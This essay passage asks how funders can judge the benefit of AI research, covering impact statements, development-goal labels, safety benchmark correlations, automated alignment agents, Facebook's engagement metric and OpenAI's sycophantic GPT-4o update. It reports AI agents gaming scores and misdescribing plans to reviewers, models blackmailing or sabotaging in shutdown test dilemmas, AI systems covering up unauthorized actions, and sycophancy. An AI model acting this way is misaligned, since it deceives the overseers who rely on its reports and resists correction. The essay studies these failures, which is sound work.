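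Most of these rules concern harm, which is reasonable for a conference but of limited use to a funder looking for benefit, since a harmless project can also be useless. The answers can also be thin. The checklist in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) gives "N/A" for broader impacts, on the grounds that the paper covers benefits, such as a more efficient diagnostic for practitioners, but no harms. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) reports no known direct path from its method to any specific societal impact. That is probably true, and more candid than inventing an application. It also shows why declarations cannot rank theoretical work, since often nobody knows what impact it will have.

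A recent change at NeurIPS bears on the third test, which asks whether undirected research would score as well. Researchers can now submit a paper as "Use-Inspired", a category that the conference's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* reserve for work designed around the needs of a specific real-world application. Reviewers judge the paper as that kind of contribution. The application could be advertising, so the category identifies research that is directed but not necessarily beneficial.

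### Whether any of this changed the research

In 2020, NeurIPS sent a group of advisers 13 papers that had strong technical reviews but raised ethical concerns. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the researchers revise the impact section or remove problematic datasets. Of these two conditions, only removing a dataset changes the research itself. These figures don't show whether an impact statement caused any of the rejections, since reviewers could raise concerns about any part of a paper.

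The effects of impact statements on what researchers choose to study are harder to detect. In 2021, Nanayakkara and colleagues thought it was too early to tell, and noted that most researchers had apparently written their statements when the work was nearly finished, after they had chosen the problem.

The best later evidence concerns ethics flags, which reviewers raise when they think a paper needs ethical scrutiny. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, searched ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with flags. Of these, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn, and the team traced 446 to a later public version. They then compared the submitted and public versions to see what had happened to the part the reviewer objected to.

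| Change in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

In the 76 papers with real changes, researchers made worthwhile improvements such as removing identifying details, obtaining consent or adding safety evaluations. But Nishi and colleagues read 25 review histories in full and found that researchers often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection. One of the three researchers they interviewed called peer review "really about an editorial process".

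The true effect could be lower than 17%, because some teams may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons, or higher, because the study could not find any projects that were abandoned because of a flag. A flag can also be mistaken, in which case ignoring it does no harm. Still, a statement that researchers write about their own finished work probably changes less than a flag from an outsider who can affect whether the paper is published.

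Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics review before the full paper, and confidential disclosure of earlier flags when researchers resubmit. The early review seems more important for steering research, because a team can still choose a different dataset or problem at that stage. Funders are better placed than conferences to run such a review, since they normally see a project before it starts.

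### "AI for social good" and the Sustainable Development Goals

Researchers who label a project "AI for social good" declare its benefit in the label. Many such projects refer to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which the member states adopted in 2015. The 17 goals, which have 169 more detailed targets, include ending poverty and hunger, improving health, and promoting peace and justice. Matching a project to a goal usually means reading the project's description and deciding which goal it is about.

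In *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (2020), Ricardo Vinuesa and colleagues asked whether AI could help or hinder each of the goals' 169 targets. A group of experts looked for published evidence and agreed on a verdict. They concluded that AI could help with 134 targets and hinder 59, so at least 24 targets must be on both lists. Knowing which target a project addresses therefore doesn't show whether its effect will be good or bad.

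In *A definition, benchmark and database of AI for social good initiatives* (2021), Josh Cowls and colleagues counted 108 projects that addressed at least one of the UN Sustainable Development Goals. They included only projects that had been in use for at least six months and had some documented positive impact. This is a much better standard than checking whether a project's topic matches a goal, but the total still counts a project that helps a hundred people the same as one that helps a million.

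Few recent projects would meet that standard. Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026), in *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, surveyed 112 papers on AI agents for social good. Only 25% reported a deployment or even a small test with real users, and 73% did not say where the system was meant to work. Researchers most often invoked the goal of peace, justice and strong institutions, but only 13% of the papers that did so named a location, although courts and governments differ greatly between countries. Nemkova and colleagues labelled the papers from titles and abstracts, so some teams may have had a place in mind without mentioning it there.

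The matching is also imprecise. Two language models did the first round of labelling, and the sets of goals they assigned to a paper overlapped by only about two thirds on average. When a paper had goals from different groups, the main analysis used the lowest-numbered one. That convention is harmless in a survey, but it would be an arbitrary way to allocate money.

Critics object, more basically, that the label requires no theory of what is good. *AI for the Common Good?!* (2018) observed that "social good" ends up being defined by a project's field, such as health or education, and by the governments and non-profit organisations involved. Software that helps a health ministry refuse treatment at lower cost would meet that definition. Calling a project "good" can then imply moral approval and make questions about its side effects seem ungracious. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) describes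 a similar argument by a critic named Moore, who suggested renaming the field AI for "not bad". It also reports Mark Latonero's concern that well-meaning companies often lack the local knowledge needed for complex social problems.

Defenders can reply that shared goals specify a topic and a beneficiary, which most of the papers in Birhane and colleagues' sample did not. Governments agreed on the goals publicly, so a laboratory cannot simply invent a definition of benefit that suits its product. Practitioners also rely on more than the goals. In *Becoming Good at AI for Good* (2021), a team of technical specialists describes the goals as a loose guide and works with outside organisations to define good outcomes for each project. The team takes on problems raised by non-profits, social enterprises and governments rather than by market demand. This helps with the third test, because companies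 would be less likely to solve these problems anyway.

The reply is right about the topic but weaker on the beneficiary, because many papers don't name a place. A health goal directs attention to sick people in general, but a funder needs to know which people the research will help and whether their health will improve.

### A project that matches a goal and has no measured effect

Suppose a team builds a model that predicts which pregnant women in a rural district will miss their clinic appointments, so that nurses can telephone them. The project fits the third goal, good health and well-being, especially its target of reducing deaths in childbirth. A local charity supports it. The model is accurate, and the team truthfully writes in its impact statement that the system could save lives and that it raises privacy concerns.

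A foundation then pays for a trial with 4,000 women, half of whom are assigned at random to receive the calls. Deaths in childbirth are too rare to compare in a trial of this size, so the researchers count births attended by a trained midwife or doctor.

| Group | Women | Attended births | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 2,000 | 1,420 | 71.0% |
| No calls | 2,000 | 1,416 | 70.8% |

The difference is 0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −2.6 to +3.0), so a small benefit is possible but a large one is very unlikely. Interviews suggest this is because most of the women knew about their appointments but had no way of getting to the clinic. Paying their bus fares might have helped, but a better prediction model would not have.

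Nothing in the project's declarations was false. A count of AI projects for health would still include the project, and another team could cite it as evidence that AI can help with the target. Cowls and colleagues' criteria should exclude it, but only because somebody ran the trial. Without the trial, the team could have described the thousands of calls that nurses made as its impact.

The foundation could have made the declaration more useful by asking, before the project began, for a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. For example, the team might have predicted that the calls would raise attended births in this district by at least five percentage points within a year, and agreed that the grant would end if the trial showed a smaller gain. Researchers would then have a reason to predict modest gains, so the foundation would also need to decide in advance how large a gain is worth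 the money.

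## Safety test scores as the proxy

Few AI projects get a trial like the one with 4,000 pregnant women, because trials are slow and expensive and most research is far from clinical use. Testing a model for harm is much quicker. A developer can ask a chatbot for help with a nerve agent a thousand times in an afternoon and count the refusals. Many research agendas therefore use safety as a proxy for benefit, and their supporters judge progress by scores on safety benchmarks.

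### Why harm is easier to agree on

People who disagree about what makes a life go well can still agree that a chatbot should not help anyone make a nerve agent, since every theory of well-being gives some reason to object to poisoning. Harmful behaviour is also easier to define than benefit, because it often shows up in a single conversation. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) defines ten kinds of failure in about a line each. For example, a model is deceptive if, under pressure, it states something it knows to be false, and sycophantic if it gives up a true answer because the user believes otherwise.

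Some people also think that safety has to come first, and that beneficial AI can wait until humanity's survival is assured. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) lists this among several "dubious intuitive arguments". The argument has some force, since people have to be alive to benefit from anything. It shows that safety matters, but it doesn't show that a given safety score measures any contribution to survival. Safety is also only a minimum requirement, since a model that refused every request would pass most tests for harmful behaviour and help nobody.

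The agreement is also narrower than it looks. CrowS-Pairs, a widely used test of bias, covers stereotypes common in the United States, in nine categories that come from American employment law. A model could do well on it and still repeat insults about caste to users in India. The question of whose benefit counts, the first of the five tests, therefore applies to harm as well.

### Whether safety scores measure anything besides capability

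Ren and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, asked whether models score better on safety benchmarks just because they are more capable. If so, a company could train a larger model and present the capability gain as safety progress. They call this safetywashing. It need not be dishonest. Researchers who want a grant have a reason to describe their work in terms of safety, and people tend to treat whatever a well-known safety team publishes as safety research.

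To find out, they needed a single number for each model's general capability. They took 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each one so that the average model scored 0 with a standard deviation of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most:

capability score of model *i* = *v*₁*B*ᵢ₁ + *v*₂*B*ᵢ₂ + … + *v*₁₂*B*ᵢ₁₂

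Here *B*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled result on benchmark *j*, and *v*ⱼ is that benchmark's weight. With only two positively correlated benchmarks, each weight would be about 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would score about 1.4. Across 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

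Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A value of 100% means the order is identical, and −100% means it is reversed. They scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer, and treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

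| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
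| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids US stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests in disguise | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capability, but their names gave little indication of which ones. More capable models were better at recognising what is ethical but behaved worse in MACHIAVELLI's games, and two versions of the same bias test, BBQ, had correlations with capability of 76.8% and −37.3%. The version with the 76.8% correlation was meant only as a check on the other, but Ren and colleagues found that developers such as Google DeepMind still reported it as a safety result.

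Two ways of scoring calibration show how capability gets into a safety measure. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = (calibration error)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

where *a* is the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence. Suppose model A is always 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Model B is always 80% sure and is right 95% of the time, so it misjudges itself by 15 points, but its Brier score is 0.0225 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.07. By this measure, B looks much better calibrated than A. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had one of 20.1%.

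### Differential progress and its limits

Ren and colleagues want safety research to aim at differential progress, which means improving safety more than a model's other properties. One way to apply this is to compare a new model with others of similar capability. If its truthfulness score rises from 60 to 75, but models as capable as the new one usually score 73, only two of the 15 points count as differential progress. Ren and colleagues also recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark should report how strongly it correlates with capability.

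Ren and colleagues have applied the third of the five tests, whether undirected research would score as well, more thoroughly than anyone else has applied it to a proxy for benefit. But a benchmark that fails this test may still measure something important. A clinic choosing between two chatbots should want the one that repeats fewer medical myths, even if that is because it is more capable. Ren and colleagues would reply that a problem which disappears as models grow does not need safety researchers. That is reasonable advice for a funder with a limited budget, but people can come to harm in the years before a better model is available.

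The correlations are also imprecise. Discrim-Eval's correlation of 33%, calculated from 26 models, has a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 64%, so the test could belong on either side of the 40% line. The companies with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, and the correlations would then partly reflect that training. This cannot be the whole explanation, because TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 69.7% among base models, which have not yet had safety training. The results describe the models of 2024, and developers have changed their training since then. Ren and colleagues say that the correlations need regular checking.

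A low or negative correlation does not make a benchmark good, either. On WMDP, a model that knows nothing gets the best possible result. Differential progress therefore has to include keeping useful abilities. The Center for AI Safety describes how researchers seem to manage this by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. In early results on small models, of up to about 7 billion parameters, the filters reduced hazardous knowledge and left general performance intact.

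Later work has moved towards measuring what people can do with a model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes harmful capability uplift as a core measure. This is how much more harm a user could cause with the model than with conventional tools. If 10% of novices could complete a dangerous procedure using a search engine and 12% could with the model, the uplift would be two percentage points, however well the model does on a written test. This is the same kind of difference as *T* − *C* in the tutoring example, and it is similarly expensive to measure because it requires human participants. Written tests also go out of date. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation RAND, found that many tasks no longer distinguished between models, and that recent gains were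 mostly on the difficult tasks that may matter most for real risks.

### What happens when safety research gets a target

Because these failures are measurable, machines can now work on them. Chen and colleagues set up teams of five AI agents, all based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and gave each team one of the ten failures. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour and received a score. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

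The score depended on three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated what fraction of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed, so a rise from 60% to 80% counted as 0.5. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third would have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so the agents had a reason to improve on all of them. The agents could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

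The design comes close to meeting the standard of differential progress because it compares a model with itself before and after training. The check would detect losses of capability but not gains, though half an hour of training is unlikely to make a model much more capable.

For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved results on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods the team selected for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the failures in nearly every comparison on Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversations of up to five turns. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

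Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, to spend up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans had one attempt and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. But the agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

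Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated to raise their scores in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Others built training data to resemble the benchmark, or misdescribed their plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating. The rate is low, but these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

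In a further experiment, a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples raised that version's alignment score to 65%, close to the 72% of the model Anthropic released after full alignment training. This result is harder to interpret than the earlier ones because the agents optimised for Petri itself, so Petri was no longer an independent check. *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* also describes such evaluations as "only proxies for real-world misalignment" and notes that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive training on other tasks.

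### When the training resembles the test

Chen and colleagues used several varied benchmarks, which are harder to satisfy superficially than one. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen with a narrower target. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model about to be shut down can blackmail the engineer responsible. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

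The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well. Kutasov and colleagues tried this on Claude Sonnet 4 and compared it with other training data. They measured the amount of data in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Training data | Tokens | Bad behaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
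| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows did equally well on the test, but they differed in how far the improvement carried over to other situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained to give advice had the best overall misbehaviour score in the audits of the models compared, although its training data never put the AI itself in a dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had also trained on test-like dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

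Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on cases like the test is risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Before the training, the developers could tell from the 22% rate that something was wrong. Afterwards, they would have had the same problem without knowing it from the test. A funder who saw only the test results would have had no reason to prefer one dataset over the other, except that the advice dataset was cheaper.

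The improvement depends on how the answers are written as well as on the subject of the advice. The team had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of bad behaviour in the test dilemmas was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Kutasov and colleagues think the rewritten answers teach a model why some actions are better than others, though they admit they do not fully understand the effect.

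In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) taught models different written principles, then gave them identical examples of good behaviour. The models learned different values. The same set of good examples evidently fits more than one set of principles, so a high score on similar examples doesn't show which set a model has learned.

### Choosing between safety projects

A laboratory with a benchmark can try many methods and keep the best, but a funder more often has to choose between projects before they have results, and the projects may not share a benchmark. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make such choices for safety research.

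Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers then scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points above the other. A model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

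The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked the researcher's choice 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The study estimated that other experts would have agreed with the researcher 77% of the time. Because there were so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points, and most models were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

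Some of the models' errors look fixable. Baig and colleagues found that models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the original question, though the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals came from different questions, which implies that it did worse than chance on the 18 pairs in which they came from the same question. Models also changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places.

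The human results may be more worrying for a funder. Before discussion, and counting judgments of any confidence, researchers comparing proposals agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so a foundation that asked one expert to choose between two such proposals could expect a second expert to disagree almost half the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion when only strongly confident judgments were counted, and the 77% applies only to pairs with a large difference in score. Real applications probably differ more than proposals that one model wrote in answer to one question, so actual panels may agree more often.

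A LessWrong reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers also had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, and objected that neither they nor the models had the resources for a considered opinion. More time might well improve agreement, but it would not establish validity, because experts can agree on a proposal that produces nothing useful, and the benchmark contains no information about which projects would have succeeded. *TastyBench*, which also tries to measure research judgement, replaces expert opinion with the rate at which a paper gathers citations. Citations at least come after the choice of project, but *TastyBench* acknowledges that citation rate is probably a flawed proxy, and a widely cited paper may not improve safety.

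AI systems that beat experienced researchers at improving a safety score are barely better than chance at predicting which safety project an expert would back. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues did the part that requires judgement themselves when they chose the ten failures and the benchmarks. They point out that a new or rare failure may have no benchmark, which would leave their agents with nothing to optimise.

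*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that much alignment research is of this harder kind. Even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to sabotage the work, their results could look convincing and contain systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. Developers would then release a misaligned model, believing they had fixed it. This argument is hard to test because, by assumption, nobody sees the errors, but the 53% agreement gives some reason to doubt that human reviewers would catch them.

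If automated research agents can improve a safety benchmark for $4 an hour, it is hard for funders to justify paying people to do the same thing. Grants are probably better spent finding failures that nobody has measured yet and building tests for them.

### A research team that chose a nearer goal

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms inside neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the team now focuses on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

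Some of the stated reasons are about why the work is needed. Developers catch many problems by reading what a model writes while it reasons, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so looking inside them has become more urgent. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", which is a reason for caution about the good results in "Teaching Claude Why" and makes it more important to predict what a given kind of training will do.

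Other reasons concern feasibility. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text are improving. Anthropic already bases some monitors on them, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

The nearer goal is easier to evaluate than complete understanding. Anthropic can check whether a monitor catches misbehaviour that people miss when they read the model's output, and could drop the monitor if it does not. It would be much harder to say how far along the search for complete understanding was, or what result should have ended it. This is a good reason to prefer the nearer goal, but the same kind of reason would have counted against number theory in 1950, decades before it was used in public-key cryptography.

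Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it can tackle directly, with experiments to measure progress. Each decision makes sense for the company that made it, but together they leave fewer people working on the longer-term question. A foundation that still thinks the question is important may now do more good by funding that work than it would have when both companies were funding it. No safety benchmark could settle whether to do so, and given the evidence from TASTE, the foundation should expect its advisers to disagree.

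## User approval and engagement as the proxy

A foundation whose advisers disagree about which project does the most good could look at what users choose. Technology companies do this by counting thumbs-ups, comments, return visits and minutes of use. These counts cost almost nothing to collect, and they track benefit if people like what is good for them and drop what isn't. This is a cruder version of the preference theory behind assistance games, because a click records a momentary reaction and nobody asks the reason for it. Facebook in 2018 and OpenAI in 2025 both adopted such measures at least partly for their users' good, and staff at both companies found that a better score did not mean a better product.

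### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed to rank posts higher if it predicted they would get friends talking to each other, as Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together*. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted Facebook's services to be "good for people's well-being", according to VOA Learning English's *Facebook Feed to Show Less News, More Personal Posts*. Research had suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends, and Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

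The company also had a commercial motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported, based on internal documents, that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared people would eventually stop using the site. Facebook therefore expected one measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), to both improve users' well-being and keep them active.

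A team had just over a month to decide how much each interaction should count. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz gives the values the team chose for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A comment of five different words could count as significant, so a stranger's short insult could earn 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, while a stranger's like earned 0.3. One BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying" drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all of them had been significant comments from strangers,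 they would have earned 144,000 points, compared with 4,800 for the same number of likes.

The measure had weak construct validity even before anyone tried to exploit it. Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about how, and many put little value on having their posts reshared. But the team also based the points on experiments that measured how many new posts people wrote after getting extra likes or comments. The points therefore partly reflected how well an interaction kept people posting, which is different from how much it benefited them. Nieman Lab (2021) explained that Facebook gave reaction emojis, including the angry one, five times the value of a like because it took them as a sign of a stronger emotional response.

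By the company's own figures, the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Posts from close contacts were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt their feeds had become worse. That November, an internal analysis of BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers found that posts with more negative comments got more clicks. According to Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a ‘Like’*, data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. A staff member had suggested early on that favouring controversial posts might have this sort of effect.

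People outside the company also adapted to the formula, as in the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. A Polish party's social media team told Facebook that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. This is weak evidence on its own, since a party that runs a nasty campaign has good reason to blame an algorithm. Facebook's own analyses are more convincing because the company had no such reason to fault its formula.

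Staff proposed several corrections, including no longer boosting posts that the system predicted long chains of strangers would reshare. Facebook did this for civic and health information in the spring of 2020, but Zuckerberg was reluctant to go further. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, summarised his position for colleagues: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook could now reject a change meant to protect users' well-being because it lowered MSI, a measure introduced for the same purpose. The company did, however, cut the angry reaction's weight to 1.5 points, and in 2020 it decided to cut it to zero after asking its communications staff whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

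Facebook disputed the Journal's account. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, denied that the company ignored inconvenient research, argued that some proposed fixes have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, and said that researchers had not settled how social media affects well-being. This last point is a fair reason to question how much harm the change did, since neither Metz nor Hagey and Horwitz describe a trial that measured well-being itself, but it is a poor defence of the measure because Facebook had used the same unsettled research to present the change as good for well-being.

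All of this is now history. Facebook has revised the formula many times, and these weights say nothing about how its feed works today.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

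OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' clicks could have this effect. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

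OpenAI did not publish the weights, but invented numbers show how changing them can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he will quit his job tomorrow to sell candles. A frank answer that asks about his savings scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs-ups make up 10% of the reward, the frank answer gets 0.76 and the flattering one 0.54. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer gets 0.66 and the frank one 0.64, so training pushes the model towards flattery in similar conversations.

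Most of OpenAI's checks before release looked good. Automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness gave generally positive results. Safety tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares them with the rest, people seemed to like the update. But this kind of test relies on thumbs-ups, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups should do well on it, so the test gave little independent evidence.

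Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch felt that this one's behaviour was slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to its positive metrics and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

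OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. More importantly, it committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or personality, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. This counts as a change under the fifth of the five tests, because doubts that the company could previously overrule can now stop a launch. But the decision now depends on the judgement of a few employees, and in April 2025 the experts were right without knowing exactly why.

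### Sycophancy since the update

The thumbs-up signal may explain why one update made GPT-4o worse, but sycophancy does not depend on such signals. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training. The base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it on example answers, then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The table shows the three models' average scores.

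| Test | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validates the user, avoids direct advice or accepts a doubtful premise | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more to blame than users' preferences. Their study suggests that removing the thumbs-up signal would leave a good deal of sycophancy in place. It doesn't show that OpenAI misdiagnosed its GPT-4o update, because the models studied have at most 8 billion parameters and none learned from live thumbs-up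 data as GPT-4o did.

The problem persists in much newer models. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each request mentioned which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. There has been no significant trend in either direction since 2024, so if companies have become better at catching sycophancy since April 2025, this measure does not show it.

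Scores like these depend on how researchers word their prompts. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reviews evidence that models respond quite differently to a question than to an assertion with the same content, and that researchers often use an AI judge without checking whether people would agree with it. Conlon and Schwardmann did check their judge against human raters and found a strong correlation. However, they rated only each model's first reply, and tested only economic decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away. A model might behave better or worse with a user in distress.

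### Whether sycophantic advice leads to worse decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment gives some reason not to treat sycophancy as a direct measure of harm. They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each and asked which way they were leaning. Only some participants then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, so one would expect it to push people further apart, as 82% of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed predicted.

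Talking to the chatbot instead brought participants with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made their answers more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the arguments and discounted the flattery. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, the convergence nearly disappeared, and participants found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Sycophancy therefore reduced the benefit of the advice, but people who talked to an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot were still better informed than people who had no chatbot.

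Participants' dislike of extra flattery seems to conflict with OpenAI's A/B test, in which users liked the more sycophantic model. Both results could hold if approval rises with flattery up to a point and then falls. A company that followed users' ratings would then avoid making its chatbot absurdly obsequious, but it might still make the chatbot flatter users much more than is good for them.

### Whether people who like a chatbot are better off

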